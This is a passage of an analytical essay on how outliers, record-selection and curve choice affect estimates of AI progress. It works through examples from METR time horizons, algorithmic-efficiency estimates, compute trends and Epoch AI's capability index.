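These differences grow quickly in a forecast. Time horizons grow about 21-fold in two years if they double every 165 days, and 48-fold if they double every 131 days. Starting from the corresponding estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, the old trend would reach roughly 100 hours in November 2027 and the new trend roughly 260 hours.

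| Models in the fit | Old doubling time | New doubling time | Old growth in two years | New growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 13-fold | 13-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 21-fold | 48-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | about 105-fold | about 300-fold |

The trend since 2019 hardly changed, but this isn't independent confirmation, because METR reused its old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Those three models are the earliest on the chart, where leverage is highest, so they would have kept the trend line in place however much GPT-5's estimate changed.

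The table also shows that the starting year matters more than the revision did. Moving the start from 2023 to 2024 cuts the new doubling time by another 42 days. A forecaster who quotes only one of these numbers has already made a larger choice than whether to keep any particular model. (Breakpoint fits, which estimate from the data when a new slope began, have the same difficulty with few models on each side.)

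### The dispute over Grok 3

Outliers cause similar problems when estimating how quickly training comes to need less computation. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how fast the computation needed to train a model of a given ability is shrinking. Aaron Scher wrote the analysis as a member of the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI.

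Scher measured ability with the Intelligence Index from the company Artificial Analysis, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of several scores on the index, Scher selected the models that reached that score with less training computation than any earlier model. These models form a running minimum, the counterpart of the running maximum used to trace state-of-the-art scores. The slope of a line through them, on a logarithmic scale, is the rate of progress at that score. The weighted mean of the slopes was 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, a 57-fold annual reduction in training computation. The median was 1.21, or 16-fold. Earlier work on the years up to 2023, which looked only at the main training phase, found about a threefold annual reduction.

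Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, objected that the result was mainly due to two models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. Both are widely believed to have used huge amounts of computation to make up for inefficient methods. Later models could therefore match them with a small fraction of the computation, which would look like very fast progress. Shah expected that removing the two models would return the estimate to about the earlier figure.

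Scher removed both models and reran the analysis. The weighted mean fell from 1.76 to 1.64, or from 57-fold to 44-fold a year, and the median stayed at 1.21. Shah accepted that the original claim was wrong, but thought the drop was still large for two data points and suspected that Grok 3 accounted for all of it.

The published weights support that suspicion. Among the models in the analysis, Grok 3 was the first to reach an index score of 45. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later, with what is estimated to be a fraction of the computation. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had come out first, Grok 3 would not have been on the curve. Removing Grok 3 lowers the slope at that level from 4.48 to 3.52, and that level has 8 of the 68 units of weight. The weighted mean should therefore fall by 0.96 × 8/68, or 0.11, which is nearly all of the 0.12 drop.

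The median didn't change because both slopes are far above it. Robust fitting uses the same idea to limit how much any single point affects a fitted line. But a stable median doesn't make the slope at that level believable. Even without Grok 3, that slope implies a 3,300-fold saving every year and is based on less than seven months of data.

Some of the other levels had even less data. Scher tested each one by removing one model at a time and, correctly, rebuilding the running minimum after each removal. At an index score of 10, only three models were on the curve, and the slope ranged from 0.06 to 7.0 depending on which was removed. That is a saving of between 1.15-fold and ten-million-fold per year. Shah saw this kind of spread as a sign that the method was unreliable. Scher replied that it was a reason not to trust the exact figure, and gave a personal estimate of 20-fold with an 80% interval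 from twofold to 200-fold. That interval summarizes the evidence better than the 60 in the title, given how much the individual slopes vary.

They also disagreed about what the estimate should measure. Shah suggested separate estimates for catching up with inefficient models such as Grok 3 and for catching up with the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models, because an average of the two describes neither. OpenAI's o1 reached about the same level as Grok 3 earlier and plausibly used less computation, but the analysis left it out because there was no good estimate of its training computation. If o1 had been included, Grok 3 might have dropped off the curve without anyone having to argue for removing it.

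Looking for influential models was most useful before publication. In an early version of the analysis, the estimated trend was about 200-fold a year. Scher checked the models that most affected the trend lines and found that Epoch's database had wrong computation figures for two of them, Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Aya Expanse 8B. Correcting figures like these changed the estimate far more than later removing Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B.

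## Statistical rules for removing or down-weighting outliers

Leave-one-out slopes show how much a model affects the trend, but not whether to remove or down-weight it. Statisticians have several standard rules for making that decision, though some work badly on short curves of record models.

In a small example, eight models come out one quarter apart and score 100, 103, 107, 109, 112, 116, 118 and 131. The last score is wrong and should be 121. Least squares gives a slope of 12 points a year with the correct score and 15.3 with the wrong one.

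### Cut-offs by distance from the trend

The simplest rule deletes every model that lies too many standard deviations from the line:

z = (score − score predicted by the line) / s

Here s is the standard deviation of the models' distances from the line, and analysts often set the cut-off at 2 or 3. In the example, the last model stays in the data because its z is only 1.85. The bad score keeps z low by inflating s and pulling the line up.

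When the trend line is fitted with the suspect model included, that model's z-score can never exceed √[(n − 2)(1 − h)], where n is the number of models and h is the suspect model's leverage. For the last of eight equally spaced models, the limit is 1.87, so a cut-off of 2 would never flag it, however large the error in its score.

If the analyst fits the line only to the other seven models, the last score is 9.6 points above the prediction, which is about 14 times the prediction's standard error. This method can still fail when two bad scores are close together, because each makes the other look normal.

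A cut-off of 2 standard deviations would remove none of Epoch AI's 13 reasoning-era records, since even GPT-5 Pro is only 1.9 standard deviations below the line.

### Fits that limit one model's pull

Other methods keep every model but limit how much any one of them can affect the line. The Theil–Sen method draws a line through every pair of models and takes the median of the slopes. Eight models make 28 pairs, and the bad score affects only seven of them. Those seven slopes are all too steep, but the median stays at 12 points a year.

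Theil–Sen can tolerate bad scores in up to 29% of the models. If a fraction ε of the models have bad scores, about (1 − ε)² of the pairs contain no bad score, and this falls to one half when ε reaches 0.29. With eight models, the method can therefore tolerate two bad scores but not reliably three.

Its weakness is that it counts all pairs of models equally. Two models released two weeks apart can give an implausibly steep or even negative slope, and that slope counts as much as one measured over two years. Some versions give more weight to pairs further apart in time. On the 13 reasoning-era records, the unweighted version gives about 14.8 points a year, against 14.2 from least squares, so the choice between these two methods barely changes the estimate of the recent pace.

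A Huber fit is a compromise between least squares and the median. It squares a model's distance r from the line when the distance is small, but switches to a straight-line penalty beyond a threshold k:

loss = r²/2 if |r| ≤ k, and k|r| − k²/2 otherwise

With k set at 2 points, the Huber slope in the example is 13.3. The last model still pulls the line up, but only as much as a model 2 points above the line would. If the last model's score were 151 instead of 131, the Huber slope would stay at 13.3, while the least-squares slope would rise to 22.

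| Method | Slope with the correct last score | Slope with the bad last score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 12.0 | 15.3 |
| Last model deleted | 12.1 | 12.1 |
| Theil–Sen | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Huber, k = 2 points | 12.0 | 13.3 |

Huber fits give little protection against errors in the scores of high-leverage models. GPT-4, for instance, pulls the non-reasoning line more than two-thirds of the way towards itself, so its remaining distance from the line may be too small to exceed the threshold for down-weighting, even if its score is badly wrong.

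Neither method can restore models that an outlier has masked. If the ten-point error affects the fifth model instead of the last, that model scores 122 and the three later models no longer count as records, leaving five points to fit. Least squares on those five gives 20 points a year and Theil–Sen gives 15. With all eight models, they give 12.5 and 12. Restoring the masked models improves the estimate more than changing the fitting method does.

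### Using all the models instead of the records

Quantile regression avoids the masking problem because it never selects records. The analyst fits a line to all the models so that a fixed share of them, such as 98%, fall below it. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used this method on thousands of models to estimate what score developers can reach with a given amount of training computation. The method also works with release date in place of training computation.

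The fit minimises the pinball loss:

loss = max(τr, (τ − 1)r)

Here r is the model's score minus the line's value, and τ is the chosen share. With τ at 0.98, a model one point above the line adds 49 times as much to the loss as a model one point below. The line therefore sits near the top of the data, with about 2% of the models above it.

Zhang and colleagues didn't fit a line through the highest scores because the expected maximum, unlike a percentile, rises as developers release more models, even if the models are no better. The maximum also depends entirely on extreme cases. In their data, a small model, Benchmaxx-Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, scored 83% on one benchmark and 48% on another, while the next-best models built on the same base reached 36% and 8%. They did not investigate why, but they note that other developers usually reproduce a real improvement, while an isolated spike may come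 from leaked questions or tuning to the test.

The method needs a lot of data. With only eight models, 2% is less than one model, so the line has to lie on or above all of them. In the example, it runs from the first model to the bad last one and gives a slope of 17.7, a worse estimate than the one from least squares. Even among the roughly 230 models on Epoch AI's index, only four or five would lie above a 98% line. A 90% line would be steadier, but it would describe good models instead of the best ones. It would also fall if companies released many more small models.

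Economists face a similar problem when they estimate a production frontier, the most a firm could produce with given resources. *Robustness and inference in nonparametric partial-frontier modeling* points out that firms want unusually high output, but that a frontier shouldn't depend on a few extreme observations whose accuracy is unknown. One solution is the order-m frontier, which replaces the best observed result with the expected best of m results drawn at random.

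For AI models, an analyst could take all N models released in a given year, draw m of them with replacement, and average the highest score over all possible draws. If the scores are sorted from lowest to highest, the k-th score gets the weight

(k/N)^m − ((k − 1)/N)^m

With 50 models and m = 10, the top score has a weight of 18%. If that score is 10 points too high, the frontier rises by 1.8 points, whereas the running maximum would rise by the full 10. Keeping m fixed also removes the bias from growing competition, because the analyst compares the best of ten models in one year with the best of ten in another. The frontier still depends on the pool of models, so adding many weak ones would lower it. Simar (2002) also proposed using such frontiers to detect outliers.

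Dai, Kuosmanen and Zhou (2022), in *Partial frontiers are not quantiles*, compared quantile regression with a percentile-based method closely related to the order-m frontier. Quantile regression was generally more accurate in their simulations. The percentile-based method did worst at low percentiles, which matter little for record scores. A more relevant problem is that studies of this kind usually assume that results contain no random error, so that any shortfall from the frontier is real, but benchmark scores do contain random error.

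### Resampling the models

Jaime Sevilla, who has studied trends in AI and quantum computing, has argued that a line through record-setters is very sensitive to noise and that one early outlier can completely change it. Sevilla suggests bootstrapping the data and reporting a range of growth rates instead of a single line.

Sevilla and Riedel (2020), in *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing*, resampled a set of 39 papers on superconducting quantum computers. They drew 39 papers at random with replacement, so some appeared several times and others not at all. From each sample they rebuilt the list of records for the number of quantum bits and the error rate, fitted a trend to each, and calculated when such a computer could break RSA-2048, a common form of encryption. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 90% of the dates ran from mid-2039 to mid-2058.

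The analyst needs to resample the papers before selecting the records because, as with leave-one-out tests, masked results can return to the curve only if the analysis starts from the full list.

The bootstrap shows an outlier's influence but doesn't remove it. A given paper has a 64% chance of appearing in a sample of 39 (1 − (38/39)³⁹), so the outlier is in most samples and the median slope usually still reflects it. The curve without the outlier falls towards one end of the range. Resampling also can't produce a score higher than the observed maximum, so it can understate how much better the true frontier might be.

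The range also doesn't account for the analyst's own choices. Sevilla and Riedel's forecast became much more optimistic when they used only data from 2014 onwards. In a test on past data, one of ten results fell outside the 90% intervals, about as expected, but ten results are too few to be strong evidence that the intervals are accurate.

### How researchers treated AlphaGo in compute trends

The closest precedent for the dispute over unusual benchmark scores concerns training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* reported in 2018 that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than tenfold a year. Its chart covered well-known systems that had used a lot of compute for their time, and ended with AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind system that learned the board game Go by playing against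 itself.

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected data on 123 systems and found that the compute of ordinary models had doubled every 5.7 months since 2010. They gave each system a z-score, the number of standard deviations its log compute was above or below the mean for systems published within 1.5 years of it (a table in the paper gives two years). They dropped systems with a z-score below −2 and put systems from 2016 onward with a z-score of 0.76 or more, including the later AlphaGo systems, into a separate "large-scale" group, whose compute doubled every 9.9 months.

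Sevilla and colleagues chose these thresholds after deciding by eye which systems looked unusual. A cut-off of 0.76 is also very low for an outlier rule, since about 22% of a normal distribution lies above it. In their check of different thresholds, 20 of the 83 systems from 2016 onwards, or 24%, qualified as large-scale. The rule alone is therefore weak evidence that these systems formed a distinct group, and they say they aren't confident in the distinction. However, the large-scale doubling time was fairly stable, rising only from 10.3 to 11.6 months when they lowered the threshold to 0.54.

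The choice of period explains more of the difference from OpenAI's figure than leaving out the large-scale systems does. From AlexNet to AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, the doubling time for all systems in the larger dataset is 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's 3.4. Leaving out the large-scale systems raises it to 4.5 months, while keeping them and extending the data to 2022 raises it to 5.7.

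AlphaGo Zero raised estimates of compute growth when it was the last model in the period measured, and lowered them when it was the first. In a 2021 analysis that Sevilla and colleagues discuss, Alex Lyzhov found that GPT-3 in 2020 needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero in 2017. This suggested a doubling time of more than two years, right after OpenAI had measured one of 3.4 months.

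The two largest AlphaGo systems, Master and Zero, also kept other models from counting as records. The paper's data on record-setting systems from 2016 to 2022 include seven records with these two and nine without them, so removing them must have restored four others. Their removal shortened the estimated doubling time from 8.5 to 7.5 months and made the line fit the remaining points much better.

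In 2024, Epoch AI replaced the 0.76 rule with a simpler one that counts a model as frontier if it ranks among the ten largest by training compute when it is released. A giant outlier takes only one of the ten places, so smaller models released after it can still qualify. On the same data, the old rule gave growth of 3.7 times a year and the new one gave 5.3 times.

The choice of cut-off hardly affects the measured growth rate, which stayed between 5.15 and 5.44 times a year for every cut-off from the top 5 to the top 20. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) still uses the top 10, although another Epoch AI description of the dataset gives the top 5.

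The new rule didn't completely solve the AlphaGo problem. Over the whole period from 2010, growth was 5.3 times a year with or without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. But when Epoch AI allowed the trend to change around 2018, recent growth was 3.3 times a year with them and 4.2 without. It published both figures but preferred the second because the two systems were unusual game players that spent most of their compute on simulated games, a reason that doesn't depend on where they fall on the chart.

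A similar rule would help with benchmark scores. In the earlier example of six models, where model D scores five points too high, accepting any model that ranks first or second at release would restore E and F and lower the slope from 21 to 13. But companies often release several versions of a model at once, and these could fill most of a top ten.

### The risk of discarding a real acceleration

All these methods can hide the start of a real acceleration. The first model of a faster trend looks exactly like an outlier, so a rule that removes surprising points will also remove that model, and progress will then look steady.

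Sudden jumps in past technologies were rare in any given year, which gives some reason to doubt a single high point. A study of 37 technological trends, cited by Sevilla and Riedel, found robust discontinuities in 32% of them, but at a rate of only about 0.1% per trend per year. But this is a weak guide to AI, because reasoning models have already brought one jump within the short history of the ECI.

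The best reply to the objection is to reduce the weight of a surprising model without deleting it, publish the fit with and without the adjustment, and repeat both when successors arrive. In the eight-model example, suppose 131 might be correct after all. Two more models are enough to separate the possibilities:

| Method | After eight models | If the next two score 137 and 143 | If the next two score 124 and 127 |
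|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares, all models | 15.3 | 18.8 | 13.1 |
| Theil–Sen, all models | 12.0 | 18.5 | 12.0 |

The eighth model does not affect the Theil–Sen estimate at first, but the estimate rises nearly to the least-squares one once two successors also reach the higher level. If the successors return to the old line, both estimates end up close to 12. The analyst has to include all ten models, because neither successor sets a record in the second case. At the recent median of about seven weeks between changes at the top, waiting for two successors would take roughly three months.

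A cut-off that keeps using the old trend doesn't correct itself this way. The trend from the first seven models predicts 124.5 for the ninth and 127.5 for the tenth. Scores of 137 and 143 would be further from those predictions than 131 was from its predicted value, so the rule would discard them too, and it would keep discarding models for as long as the acceleration lasted.

With enough models, quantile regression can show when a fitted line is out of date. If a new training method raises what developers can achieve, more than 2% of the next period's models will score above the old 98% line. Zhang and colleagues treat a consistent excess as a reason to refit the line. In their data, the old line stayed within two percentage points of its target on four of six benchmarks, but too many new models exceeded it on difficult mathematics problems. A single contaminated model could not have caused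 much of that excess, because it counts as only one model however high it scores.

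## Telling a one-off jump from a faster trend

Even after an analyst has confirmed that an unusually high score is valid, it may be ordinary scatter, a one-off jump, or the start of faster progress. Analysts usually need scores from later models to tell which, but they can already check how far the score lies outside the range that the old trend predicts.

### How surprising one score is

Epoch AI draws a 90% prediction interval around the trend lines in its September 2026 analysis. The interval covers two kinds of uncertainty. The scores behind the line are uncertain, so Epoch resampled the index 500 times and fitted a new trend each time. Record models also scatter around even a well-estimated line, so Epoch adds a bell-shaped spread around each of the 500 lines and averages the results:

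F(score at date t) = (1/500) × Σ F_ν[(score − a − b × t) / s]

Here a, b and s are the intercept, slope and typical scatter in one resample. F_ν is Student's t distribution, which has wider tails than the normal distribution when there are few data points. The interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the average.

On 9 June 2026, the trend line is at 161.9 and the interval runs from 158.9 to 166.9. Claude Fable 5 came out that day and scored 162.5, close to the middle of the interval. The comparison is slightly circular because the fit includes Fable 5, but a line fitted to the other 12 records gives almost the same value, 161.8. A model released that day would have needed to beat the trend by 5 points, or about four months of progress, to land above the interval. By the end of December 2026, that margin grows to 6.4 points because the line extends further beyond its data.

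Even if the trend holds, each new record has a one-in-twenty chance of scoring above the interval. With about seven records a year, the chance of at least one such score within a year is about 30%, assuming the records are independent.

The interval can also miss the start of a real change. On the day o1-mini came out in September 2024, Epoch's line for non-reasoning models stood at 132.6, with an upper limit of 137.7. The first reasoning model on the curve scored 136.6, which was high but within the interval. Only o1, three months later, clearly exceeded it, with 142.7 against an upper limit of 139.2. (Epoch fitted the line with hindsight, so a forecaster at the time would have had a less certain one.)

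### How often other technologies jumped

A distance in points means little to someone who doesn't know the scale. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) instead measures how many years early an advance arrived:

jump in years = (new record − previous record) / past yearly rate − years since the previous record

Suppose a technology has improved by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. At that rate, reaching 800 would have taken 100 years, so a new record of 800 today is 95 years early. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything above that large. It calls a jump robust if, in its subjective judgement, the earlier trend was clear enough that no plausible continuation would have reached the new point.

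The project looked at 38 trends, from bridge spans to the speed of transatlantic messages, and updated its results in 2020. It found 88 jumps of at least ten years of progress, but only 14 of them, from ten events, were both large and robust. On average, 1.4% of new data points in a trend were large, robust jumps. That rate is probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends they expected to contain jumps. The two AI trends, in image recognition and computer chess, had no jumps of ten years or more.

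AI Impacts' ten-year threshold is too high for a field whose main index covers only a few years. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had held the record of 130.0 for 84 days when o1-mini beat it by 6.6 points. At the old rate of 6.4 points a year, that gain would have taken just over a year, so it came about ten months early. This is far below the threshold, but a steeper trend followed.

The size of a jump also depends on the curve used to extrapolate the past. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that it was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in the size of large naval ships. But those ships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and on a curve that follows this acceleration, the lead shrinks to 11 or 13 years.

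Progress after a jump differed from case to case. After the *Great Eastern*, about forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship. High-temperature superconductors brought a jump in 1987 equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate, and the record temperature then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year instead of 0.41. Faster progress after a jump may be common. Grace counted 15 trends with a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking, but it suggests that forecasters should take the possibility of faster progress more seriously after a real jump.

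In *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (2023), Erdil and Sevilla analysed 1,552 improvements on 435 machine-learning benchmarks. They measured each improvement in log odds, a scale on which halving the error rate from 20% to 10% counts about as much as halving it from 2% to 1%. Improvements tended to shrink as records accumulated, but at any given stage, the range of sizes that should contain 95% of improvements spans a factor of about 54. An improvement roughly ten times as large as recent ones should occur about once in 50 records.

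An analyst who follows 100 benchmarks, each with three new records a year, should therefore expect about six such improvements annually. The true rate may be lower because the data came from Papers With Code, which has many gaps. A combined index such as the ECI should also jump less often than a single benchmark, since a leap on one test moves the index only a little.

Lasting changes of pace seem to have been rarer in the study's other dataset, on speedrunning, where players compete to finish a video game as fast as possible. Of Erdil and Sevilla's 25 series, each with at least 50 world records, only a few showed a clear break in the trend, and none seemed to have two.

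### Why one new point can't settle it

Four simple models describe what may have happened at a date T:

- Single line: y = a + b × t
- One-off jump: y = a + b × t + c × J
- Slope change: y = a + b × t + d × max(0, t − T)
- Both: y = a + b × t + c × J + d × max(0, t − T)

J is 0 before T and 1 afterwards. The size of the jump is c, and d is the change in the yearly rate.

Suppose records have risen by 12 points a year and reached 100 in month 0. The next model arrives in month 3 and scores 109 instead of the expected 103. If the change began in month 0, the extra 6 points only tell us that c + d/4 = 6. A jump of 6 points fits perfectly, as does an increase of 24 points a year in the slope, or a jump of 3 with an increase of 12. One equation can't determine two unknowns. The later models can:

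| Explanation of the 109 | Month 3 | Month 6 | Month 9 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error, old trend continues | 109 (true score 103) | 106 | 109 | 112 |
| One-off jump of 6 points | 109 | 112 | 115 | 118 |
| Jump of 3 points, then 24 points a year | 109 | 115 | 121 | 127 |
| No jump, 36 points a year from month 0 | 109 | 118 | 127 | 136 |

Even the second model may not be enough. If each score has an error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the slope between months 3 and 6 has a standard error of 8.5 points a year, so an analyst can't reliably tell 12 points a year from 24. With all four models, the standard error falls to 2.7. The analyst also has to include any models that the score of 109 masks.

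### The break in 2024

In December 2025, Epoch AI tested for a change of slope using the 17 record models in its longer history of the index. It fitted two straight segments that had to meet at a break, tried 5,000 possible break dates and kept the one with the smallest squared errors. The best-fitting break date was 8 April 2024. Capability rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, 1.85 times as fast.

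Two segments always fit at least as well as one line, so Epoch compared them using the Akaike information criterion, or AIC:

AIC = n × ln(sum of squared errors / n) + 2k

Here n is the number of models and k is the number of fitted parameters, so each extra parameter raises the score by 2, and a lower score is better. The single line had an AIC of 48.8 and the two segments had 43.6, a difference that favours the break by about 13.5 to 1. BIC, a stricter criterion, also favoured the break, with 47.0 for the two segments and 50.4 for the single line. When Epoch resampled the data 2,000 times, the two segments had the lower AIC in 90% of samples and the lower BIC in about 80%. The 90% interval for the speed-up ran from 1.3 to 3.1 times.

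This is good evidence against a single line, but it doesn't show that the slope changed. Epoch required the two segments to meet, so it never tested a one-off jump. In a fit to the same 17 published scores, a steady rise of 8.8 points a year with a single jump of 7.3 points at o1 has an AIC of 44.6, only one point worse than the slope change. That difference is negligible, so in December 2025 the record scores alone were not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

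Results from later models fit a slope change better than a one-off jump. If there had been only a jump, progress should have returned to about 9 points a year. Instead, the 13 reasoning-era records up to June 2026 rose by 14.2 points a year, with a standard error of about 0.6.

The 90% interval for the date of the break runs from March 2023 to August 2024. It ends before OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, but those models could still have caused the break. If progress both jumped and sped up that September, a trend made of two segments that have to meet must put the break earlier to reach the higher level. Epoch's two September 2026 trend lines show this. The reasoning line is 4.7 points above the other at o1-mini's release, and if we extend it backwards, the two cross in early February 2024.

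The estimate also depends on the apparently misdated Gemini 1.5 Pro entry. If we remove it and restore Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best break date moves to mid-May 2024 and the speed-up rises slightly, to almost two times.

### Eight curves and a forecasting test

Progress might also have sped up gradually, with no break. In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight curves on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, a mathematics index and WeirdML V2.

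| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | A separate line for each type of model | A jump, a new pace or both |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two with a break chosen by BIC | A possible change of pace |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Pace rises steadily |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Pace rises at a rate set by p |
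| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Pace grows by a fixed percentage |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Score becomes infinite at a finite date |

A flexible curve can follow past data closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI used expanding-window cross-validation. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024 and measured how well the curve predicted later scores. It then added observations one at a time, refitting the curves and repeating the test after each, until the data ran out. The main measure of accuracy was the typical error over the next six months.

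Epoch also checked whether a single AI model determined which curve ranked first. It dropped each observation in turn and recorded which curve then ranked first. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials also counted among the best performers. This is a rough stability check, not a formal significance test, but it stops an analyst from choosing a curve because of one release.

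Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, while a single line did best on WeirdML. Several accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. The three measures that showed faster progress all focus on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers, and progress on other kinds of work may not have accelerated as much.

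The choice of curve matters more for forecasting than for describing past progress. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, which reanalyses METR's task results, found that four growth shapes fitted the data equally well. With a straight line on the logarithmic scale, the time horizon reaches 125 years between June 2031 and October 2033 (a 95% interval). With a quadratic, the interval is July 2028 to March 2032.

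### When an outlier becomes the first of a new series

Sorting models by type changes which scores look unusual. The score for o1 is 8.4 points above the trend line for non-reasoning models but only 1.7 points above the line for reasoning models, so it isn't an outlier among them.

Fitting separate trends to different categories of models is risky because an analyst can put any group of high scores into a new category and find that two lines fit better than one. Epoch AI had already linked the 2024 break to reasoning models in December 2025, so when it tested the split four months later, it knew that those models had done well. The cross-validation reduces this problem but can't remove it, because someone forecasting in June 2024 had no reasoning models to fit.

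Two facts support the boundary between reasoning and non-reasoning models. OpenAI presented o1-mini and o1-preview as a new kind of model when it released them, so the category doesn't depend on the later trend. GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model from February 2025, scored 137.6, which is well inside the old trend line's interval and 5 points below o1, released two months earlier. If something other than reasoning had lifted all models, GPT-4.5 should have scored higher too.

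The boundary is not sharp, however. Epoch AI notes that, within a few months, developers used more computation per answer, relied more on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and had models write out their reasoning. Some of these changes could also help ordinary models. Epoch's sorting rule counts Moonshot's Kimi K2 as a reasoning model, although it had no reasoning mode when it came out in July 2025. It scored 140.6, almost 3 points above the extended non-reasoning line.

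To check how much depends on the boundary, we can ignore it and fit a single line through all 17 record models from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Fable 5. The line rises by 15.8 points a year, with a typical scatter of about 1.4 points. o1 and o3 stand out from it by 3.2 and 2.4 points, but nothing suggests that the pace doubled in September 2024. The slow period came earlier, as Epoch's longer history shows the record rising by only 8 points in the two years between GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus. The acceleration therefore still appears without sorting the models, but its date and its link to reasoning models are less certain.

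The best test of a boundary is how well it predicts the scores of models that came out after someone proposed it. A line through the 11 reasoning records up to March 2026 predicts 159.4 for GPT-5.5 Pro in April and 161.1 for Fable 5 in June. They scored 161.7 and 162.5, both somewhat above the forecast, so the faster pace had at least continued.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) also treats reasoning models as a separate series but reaches the opposite conclusion about future progress. It divides the time horizon into a base component and a reasoning component, each with its own S-curve. In its fit, growth in the base component began to slow just after o1-preview appeared, and growth in the reasoning component would soon slow too, so capabilities would level off without another breakthrough of similar size. A fast trend may plausibly consist of several successive jumps.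 But the study judged its curves by how well they fitted past data, which is weak evidence of where an S-curve will flatten. The ECI also shows no sign of a plateau, as the three records from March to June 2026 were all above the trend line.

### How soon an acceleration shows

Ho and colleagues used simulations to test how quickly the ECI's method could detect a real acceleration. They generated artificial models whose capability rose steadily until a chosen date and then two, four or eight times as fast. They gave each model scores on a quarter of the available benchmarks, estimated its capability from those scores and fitted two line segments to the record-holders. They counted an acceleration as detected when the second slope was steep enough relative to the first.

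When noise was moderate and all models sped up, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the moderate level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

However, the method also reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average when the pace never changed, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Suppose there is a 10% chance that progress has really sped up, and the method always detects it when it has. An alarm then raises the chance that progress has really sped up to only about 23%, because false alarms among the other 90% of cases outnumber the real ones. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to flag cases for further investigation.

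A stricter threshold would cause fewer false alarms but miss more real changes. On historical data, the same method estimated a speed-up of 1.95 times in 2024, just short of the twofold threshold, so it would have missed the break that Epoch later treated as real. The simulations included only lasting accelerations and steady progress, so they don't measure how often the method would mistake a one-off jump for a faster trend.

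An alarm also needs a baseline taken from a fixed period. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies share a rule for automated AI research based on the pace of progress. An evaluator would measure progress, establish a baseline trend and then decide whether a new model breaks it. If the baseline period moved forward every year, the trend would come to include each acceleration, and a company could gradually double its pace without ever breaking it.

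### Weighing the evidence

Four kinds of evidence help to separate the explanations, but they don't deserve equal weight:

| Evidence | Measurement error | One-off jump | Faster trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the old trend | Any size | Large at once | Often small at first |
| Unrelated benchmarks | Gain mostly disappears | Gain appears on several | Gain appears on several and grows |
| Later models | Return to the old line | Stay above it by a constant amount | Move further above it |
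| Known cause | None, or a fault in the test | A step that nobody can easily repeat | A method that developers can keep improving |

A model's distance from the trend is the weakest evidence that the pace of progress has changed. A large gap rules out ordinary noise, but cheating can produce a larger gap than any real advance. An important change can also begin with a model whose score falls inside the prediction interval, as happened with o1-mini.

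Agreement across benchmarks mainly helps rule out a faulty or over-tuned test. Ho and colleagues checked for tuning by estimating capabilities separately from nine recent benchmarks that developers advertise and ten that they don't. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the advertised set, or about two and a half months of progress, but random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps of similar size. For a single suspect model, the same comparison could show whether its lead exists only on tests that its developer had reason to target. The benchmarks have to be unrelated, though, because three measures that all rely on programming and mathematics can share the same bias.

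The same test runs can show progress speeding up on one measure but not on another. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 models with human experts at designing machine-learning experiments. One measure was how much less computation a model needed to match an expert's result. For the leading models, this advantage doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3.0 months afterwards (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). The quality of the models' final results, however, doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Newer models were reaching good results much sooner without getting much further by the end.

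Later models are the strongest evidence, especially if they come from other companies. Within ten weeks of o1's release, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored within 3 points of it, and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed it after three and a half months. Because these models came from three other developers, a fault specific to OpenAI's model was very unlikely. A lack of successors is evidence against a faster trend, but it isn't evidence that the score is wrong. GPT-4 was a real advance even though no model beat it for almost a year.

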